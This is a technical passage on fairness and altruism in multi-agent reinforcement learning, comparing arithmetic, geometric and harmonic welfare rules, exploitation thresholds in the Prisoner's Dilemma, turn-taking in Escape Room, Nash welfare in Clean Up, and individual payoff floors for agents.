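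Lowering the altruism weight w limits the donor's loss. A donor with w = 0.5 would agree to drop to 6.5 if it weighed plain scores, but to 3.5 if it weighed logarithms, so the logarithm makes it accept a larger loss here.

### What the fallback payoff blocks

With fallbacks of 10 and 1, the joint plan gives agent 1 a gain of −9. The Nash bargaining solution allows only non-negative gains, so it rules out this plan.

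Subtracting the fallbacks isn't enough, so the designer has to impose this restriction separately. Without it, a designer who maximised the sum of gains would choose the plan, because the gains of −9 and +10 add up to +1. The product of gains can also mislead when several agents lose. Gains of −2, −2 and +5 have a product of +20, which looks like an improvement on no cooperation.

If the agents can pass reward to each other, the plan becomes an acceptable exchange. It raises the total from 11 to 12, so agent 2 can compensate agent 1 for its loss and they can split the extra unit, which gives them 10.5 and 1.5.

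The restriction is very strict when agents can't compensate each other. A donor who stood to lose 0.01 could veto a transplant that would save the patient's life.

### How much altruism makes an agent exploitable?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an altruistic agent may cooperate with a partner that cooperates, or even with one that defects. The altruism weight needed in each case depends on which mean is used to combine the agents' rewards.

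Let f(x) be x for the arithmetic mean, log x for the geometric and −1/x for the harmonic. The agent maximises f(own payoff) + w × f(other's payoff). If its partner cooperates, it can cooperate as well, which gives both R, or defect, which gives it T and the partner S. It cooperates if

(1 + w) × f(R) ≥ f(T) + w × f(S)

which rearranges to

cooperation threshold: w ≥ (f(T) − f(R)) / (f(R) − f(S))

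If its partner defects, cooperating gives the agent S and the partner T, while defecting gives both P. The agent cooperates if

exploitation threshold: w ≥ (f(P) − f(S)) / (f(T) − f(P))

Above this weight, a selfish partner can defect every time and the agent will keep cooperating.

Xu and colleagues prove the cooperation threshold for logarithms. Their theorem doesn't cover the rest of the table, which follows from the same kind of comparison, with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1.

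| Rule | Cooperation threshold | Exploitation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Geometric | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Harmonic | 0.07 | 1.67 |

With these payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. Under the arithmetic mean, an agent with a weight of at least 1/3 therefore cooperates with everyone and one with a lower weight cooperates with no one, so no weight makes an agent cooperate only with cooperators.

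Under the geometric mean, any weight between 0.16 and 0.76 makes the agent cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Defecting against a cooperator would reduce the partner's reward to 1, where each unit counts for a lot, so a little altruism is enough to prevent it. Cooperating with a defector would reduce the agent's own reward to 1, so it requires much more altruism.

When the objective is fully shared (a weight of 1), an agent facing a defector compares the mean of (1, 5), the payoffs if it cooperates, with the mean of (2, 2), the payoffs if it defects. The mean of (2, 2) is 2 under all three rules, while the mean of (1, 5) is 3 under the arithmetic rule, 2.24 under the geometric and 1.67 under the harmonic. Only the harmonic agent therefore defects, which means its exploitation threshold is above 1. At full sharing, an agent is exploitable under any power mean with an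 exponent above about −0.35.

The harmonic mean blocks this sacrifice, even though it selected the plan that took agent 1 from 10 to 1. In the dilemma, both agents start at 2, so the one that sacrifices itself becomes the weakest. In the joint plan, agent 1 starts as the strongest and falls only to the level the other agent was at.

The harmonic agent's resistance to exploitation also depends on the payoffs. The harmonic mean of two scores is always less than twice the lower score, so with S = 1 and P = 2 the sacrifice is never worthwhile, however much the defector gains. If mutual defection paid 1.5 instead of 2, the exploitation threshold would fall to 0.71, and an agent at full sharing would be exploitable.

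Resistance to exploitation can also stop cooperation from starting. Suppose two agents both maximise the harmonic mean and both are defecting. If one starts to cooperate, the mean drops from 2 to 1.67, so neither has a reason to go first, although mutual cooperation would give them (4, 4), which is better for both. At full sharing, agents that maximise the arithmetic or geometric mean do have a reason to go first, because the mean rises when one of them cooperates alone.

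Each cell gives the cooperation threshold, followed by the exploitation threshold. Adding a constant to every payoff changes all these thresholds except those for the arithmetic mean.

| Added to every payoff | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.13, 1.00 | 0.04, 3.00 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.16, 0.76 | 0.07, 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.58 | 0.11, 1.00 |
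| 10 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.29, 0.39 | 0.24, 0.45 |

With 1 added, a harmonic agent at full sharing is indifferent between cooperating with a defector and defecting. With more than 1 added, it cooperates, so a selfish partner can exploit it.

Xu and colleagues' general definition subtracts the lowest payoff, which would turn S into 0 here. Under the geometric and harmonic means, an agent with any altruism at all would then cooperate with a cooperator but never with a defector. A designer who wants agents that can't be exploited therefore has to decide where to set the zero point of the payoffs before choosing w.

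### Taking turns at a costly role

In some tasks, somebody has to lose for the others to gain, whereas both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can do well at once. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* studies such a task, called Escape Room. At each step, every agent can stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. Pulling the lever reduces an agent's reward by 1. With five agents, the door opens if at least three pull the lever at the same step, and each agent standing at the door then gets a reward of 10.

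The best total reward is 17, with two agents getting +10 each and three getting −1 each. Selfish agents never learn to pull the lever and get about 0 each, so the three that pull it are worse off than they would be without cooperation. In the study, every group that learned to escape settled into fixed roles, with the same agents taking the loss from pulling the lever in every episode.

The researchers then gave each agent a ledger, a running average of what it and every other agent earned per episode. The agents can't see each other's rewards. Instead, each one learns to predict its own reward and applies that prediction to what it sees happen to the others. From the ledger, the agent calculates how far it has been ahead:

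ahead = lead / (lead + scale)

The lead is the agent's average advantage over the others, counting only those that have earned less. The scale is the size of the agent's own average plus the mean size of the others' averages. Training then reduces each positive reward by a share equal to ahead times a strength that the designer sets.

Suppose the same two agents always leave. Each leads the three lever-pullers by 11 and the other leaver by 0, for an average lead of 8.25. The scale is 13.25, so "ahead" is 8.25/(8.25 + 13.25), or about 0.38. At a strength of 1, leaving again is worth about 6.2 instead of 10. At a strength of 4, it is worth about −5.3, which is worse than pulling the lever. If the agents have taken equal turns, nobody is ahead and the deduction is zero.

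When the researchers applied the deduction from the start of training, it penalised the first agent to earn anything, and cooperation never formed. They therefore switched it on only once some agent averaged a reward of more than 2 per episode.

The table shows one of the versions tested with five agents. The last row is a calculation for agents that follow a perfect rota, not a result from the study.

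| Arrangement | Total | Worst-off agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pulls the lever | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| The same three always pull | 17 | −1 | 6.96 |
| Ledger | 13.1 | +1.3 | 7.50 |
| Perfect rota | 17 | +3.4 | 8.40 |

The agents shared the lever in all eight training runs with the ledger, and never without it. Sharing the lever spread the burden among the agents instead of requiring one to sacrifice itself, so every agent gained from cooperating over many episodes.

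It also left the group's total about a quarter below the best possible, because the agents can't tell from the ledger whose turn it is. In the version with five agents, each pulled at the first step about 35% of the time. If they choose independently, exactly three pull in 18% of episodes, which is what the researchers observed. If fewer than three pull, the door stays shut, and if more than three pull, at least one agent makes a needless sacrifice. In a related test, giving the agents one accurate, shared ledger didn't raise the total either. They would need a signal or a timetable to agree on turns.

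Rotating the sacrifice only works if each agent can recover from its turn, as when an agent that loses 1 today can earn 10 tomorrow. It doesn't work for permanent losses, such as donating a kidney.

### Sharing the work in Clean Up

The same study compared ways of training five agents in Clean Up. The researchers gave the agents other kinds of concern for one another, such as a bonus when others do well or a penalty for being ahead, and used Nash welfare only to choose among the settings. They also chose settings by total return, then trained new groups with the settings chosen each way.

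| | Selfish agents | Chosen for total return | Chosen for Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total apples | 248 | 1,405 | 1,353 |
| Nash welfare | 37 | 65 | 270 |
| Apples for the poorest agent | 5 | 5 | 252 |
| Cleaning by the two poorest agents | – | 86% | 51% |

The difference in total apples is well within the variation between training runs, but the difference in Nash welfare is far outside it. In the group chosen for total return, the two poorest agents did nearly all the cleaning. In the other group, the two poorest did about half of it, compared with the 40% they would do under an equal split.

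The two settings also used different learning methods. The one chosen for total return gave each agent a bonus based on the others' true rewards, while the one chosen for Nash welfare used estimated rewards and penalised inequality. Within any single method, total return and Nash welfare usually selected the same setting. The comparison is therefore a good reason for a designer to consider Nash welfare when choosing among trained groups, but it isn't evidence about training on Nash welfare.

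Whether the poorest agent in the group chosen for total return sacrifices itself depends on the fallback, meaning what it would get if it didn't cooperate. It gets 5 apples, about the same as the poorest selfish agent, so by that comparison it gives up almost nothing. But before training, no agent is more likely than another to end up poorest, so the fallback could also be the selfish agents' average of 50 apples. By that comparison, cooperating leaves it much worse off.

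Equal sharing was fragile. An agent that is cleaning appears to have earned little, although apples will soon grow for it. The fairest method corrected for this by adding an estimate of each agent's future reward. When the agents could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map, that estimate was misleading, and groups without memory harvested nothing.

The ledger didn't help in Clean Up. The researchers tried 24 versions of it with a method that left most of the cleaning to two agents. The best versions improved Nash welfare by no more than the variation between runs, and the four strongest cut the harvest by roughly half or more without helping the poorest agent. Their explanation is that cleaning is continuous work, unlike pulling a lever, which agents can take turns doing.

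### A Nash welfare that survives a zero

Unlike a true geometric mean, the measure in this study doesn't fall to zero when an agent gets nothing. In Clean Up, it adds 1 to every agent's average return, takes the geometric mean and then subtracts 1. In one group of three, the agents averaged 585, 425 and 0 apples:

(586 × 426 × 1)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 62

A group that leaves one of its three agents with nothing scores 62, the same as a group in which all three get 62. If that agent had picked a single apple, the group would have scored 78.

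Adding 1 also makes the measure depend on the unit. If the researchers had counted apples in tens, the same group would have scored 12.7 tens, or 127 apples, about twice as much. The measure still ranks the two groups of five in the table sensibly because 65 and 270 are so far apart. But a positive score doesn't guarantee that every agent received something, so the researchers also report the lowest individual return.

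In Escape Room, some returns are negative, so 5 is added to each return before the 1. An agent that loses 1 in every episode then counts as 5 in the geometric mean, and one that gets nothing counts as 6. Falling below the fallback payoff is only a modest loss on this scale, so the group with three permanent lever-pullers scores higher than the group in which nobody pulls.

### Who bears the cost?

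Total return in Escape Room is 17 whether the same three agents always pull the lever or all five take equal turns. Nash welfare calculated from long-run averages differs between these cases, but it doesn't show which agents make the sacrifice. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, object to single-number measures of fairness for this reason. Two groups can have the same Gini index even if one has many small inequalities and the other has a few agents far behind the rest.

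They propose a guarantee called identity-aware equity, under which every agent's score should stay within a band around the group's mean. An agent's excess is the amount by which it falls outside the band, in either direction:

excess = max(0, |score − mean| − τ × mean)

Here τ (tau) sets the width of the band. Their measure, the Minimum Reallocation of Excess (MRE), is half the sum of the absolute differences between each agent's excess and the average excess. For scores of (10, 10, 1) and τ = 0.2, the mean is 7 and the band allows scores to differ from it by 1.4. The excesses are 1.6, 1.6 and 4.6, which average 2.6, so the MRE is (1 + 1 + 2)/2 = 2. Training maximises the total reward minus a penalty that grows while the average MRE is above a limit.

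The measure doesn't provide the guarantee, because it is zero whenever all the excesses are equal, however large they are. Two agents are always equally far from their mean, so (1, 11) passes for any τ. In a group of four, (11, 11, 1, 1) also passes, although half the group gets almost nothing.

The MRE is also anonymous, in that swapping two agents' scores doesn't change it. Nguyen and colleagues calculate it for each episode, so its average is the same whether one agent is always left behind or the agents take turns. Only a separate learning signal distinguishes between agents, and it can penalise each one outside the band. A designer can use that signal to see which agents to look at, but a limit on the MRE doesn't protect any of them.

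In one of their tests, four agents compete for a single server. Adding the penalty to an earlier fairness method reduced the MRE from 10.9 to 7.4 and kept the server just as busy. But the agent with the least server time still got only 0.05 of the total, up from 0.03, when an equal split would have given each agent more than 0.2. Across the methods with the penalty, the smallest share was between 0.00 and 0.05.

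A designer who wants to protect each agent can set individual floors instead:

maximise the chosen mean, subject to x_i ≥ d_i − t_i for every agent i

Here d_i is agent i's fallback payoff and t_i is the most it can lose relative to that fallback. With a fallback of 10 and a tolerance of 2, agent 1 must keep at least 8, which rules out the plan that leaves it with 1. A donor who would drop from 10 to 9 to save a patient could no longer veto the transplant. During training, the designer could give each agent its own penalty, which grows while that agent's long-run average payoff is below its floor of d_i − t_i. A perfect rota in Escape Room would pass this test even with zero tolerance, while a group in which the same three agents always pull the lever would fail it.

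Individual floors are not anonymous between outcomes, since (10, 1) and (1, 10) no longer count as equally good. They can still be impartial in another way, because the same formula sets every agent's floor, and two agents that swapped fallbacks would also swap floors. But an agent that starts with more gets a higher floor, even if it has more only because it reached the orchard first and did nothing to deserve the advantage.

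### When is sacrifice acceptable?

A contributor doesn't need a floor for its own sake. Suppose three warehouse robots each move 12 pallets a day, and one of them can save 100 pallets by blocking a runaway conveyor, but doing so would wreck the robot. If a replacement arrives after 5 days, the owner loses 60 pallets of work and is 40 ahead, before paying for the new robot. If it takes 10 days, the owner loses 120 pallets of work and the sacrifice isn't worth it.

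The sum of the robots' output gives the right answer here as long as each training episode includes the days without the wrecked robot. If episodes end on the day of the accident, the agents will learn to sacrifice themselves too readily, because the later lost output is never counted. The geometric mean can instead rule out a sacrifice that any owner would want, because it is close to zero whenever one robot's output is.

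Software is easier to replace than machinery, because ending one copy of a shared network loses only what that copy had learned since it started. That loss can still matter, for example if the copy was the only agent to have explored part of a maze.

In a team of contributors, unequal roles may not be a sacrifice. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, trained six Clean Up agents that shared all their rewards equally. Typically, four cleaned the river and two picked apples. The group scored a perfect 1 for equality because every agent received the same shared reward, although the cleaners ate very little. Earlier work had treated such specialisation as unequal labour, but Radke and colleagues interpret it as agents learning the roles their team needs. This is reasonable if all the apples go to one owner, but if each agent picks for a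 different household, four households get almost no apples despite the perfect equality score.

The same experiment shows that a team can assign too many agents to work that earns no reward itself. With fully shared rewards, twice as many agents cleaned as necessary. When the researchers divided the six agents into two or three smaller teams, usually only two cleaned and four picked, and the group harvested more.

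*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) explains why shared rewards draw agents into such work. It describes a setting with two places, where visiting the first gives no reward but makes one available at the second. An agent that learns only from its own reward gets nothing for visiting the first place. If it shares rewards with n − 1 teammates, it receives at least 1/n of the reward whenever one of them is at the second place to collect it. A larger team makes that more likely, but also makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions helped. An agent trained this way has only the team's reward to pursue, so it doesn't have to overcome an interest of its own.

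When an agent acts for a person, the designer may be sacrificing something that only that person should choose to give up. Setting w = 1 in someone's self-driving car, for example, gives up the passenger's time on their behalf. Most passengers would accept half a minute's delay to let an ambulance through, but few would accept arriving an hour late every day so that strangers could save slightly more time in total. If each passenger chose the tolerance in their own floor, they could accept small delays and refuse large ones. Some would set it to zero and still benefit from the delays others accept, so the designer might have to require a small minimum tolerance from everyone.
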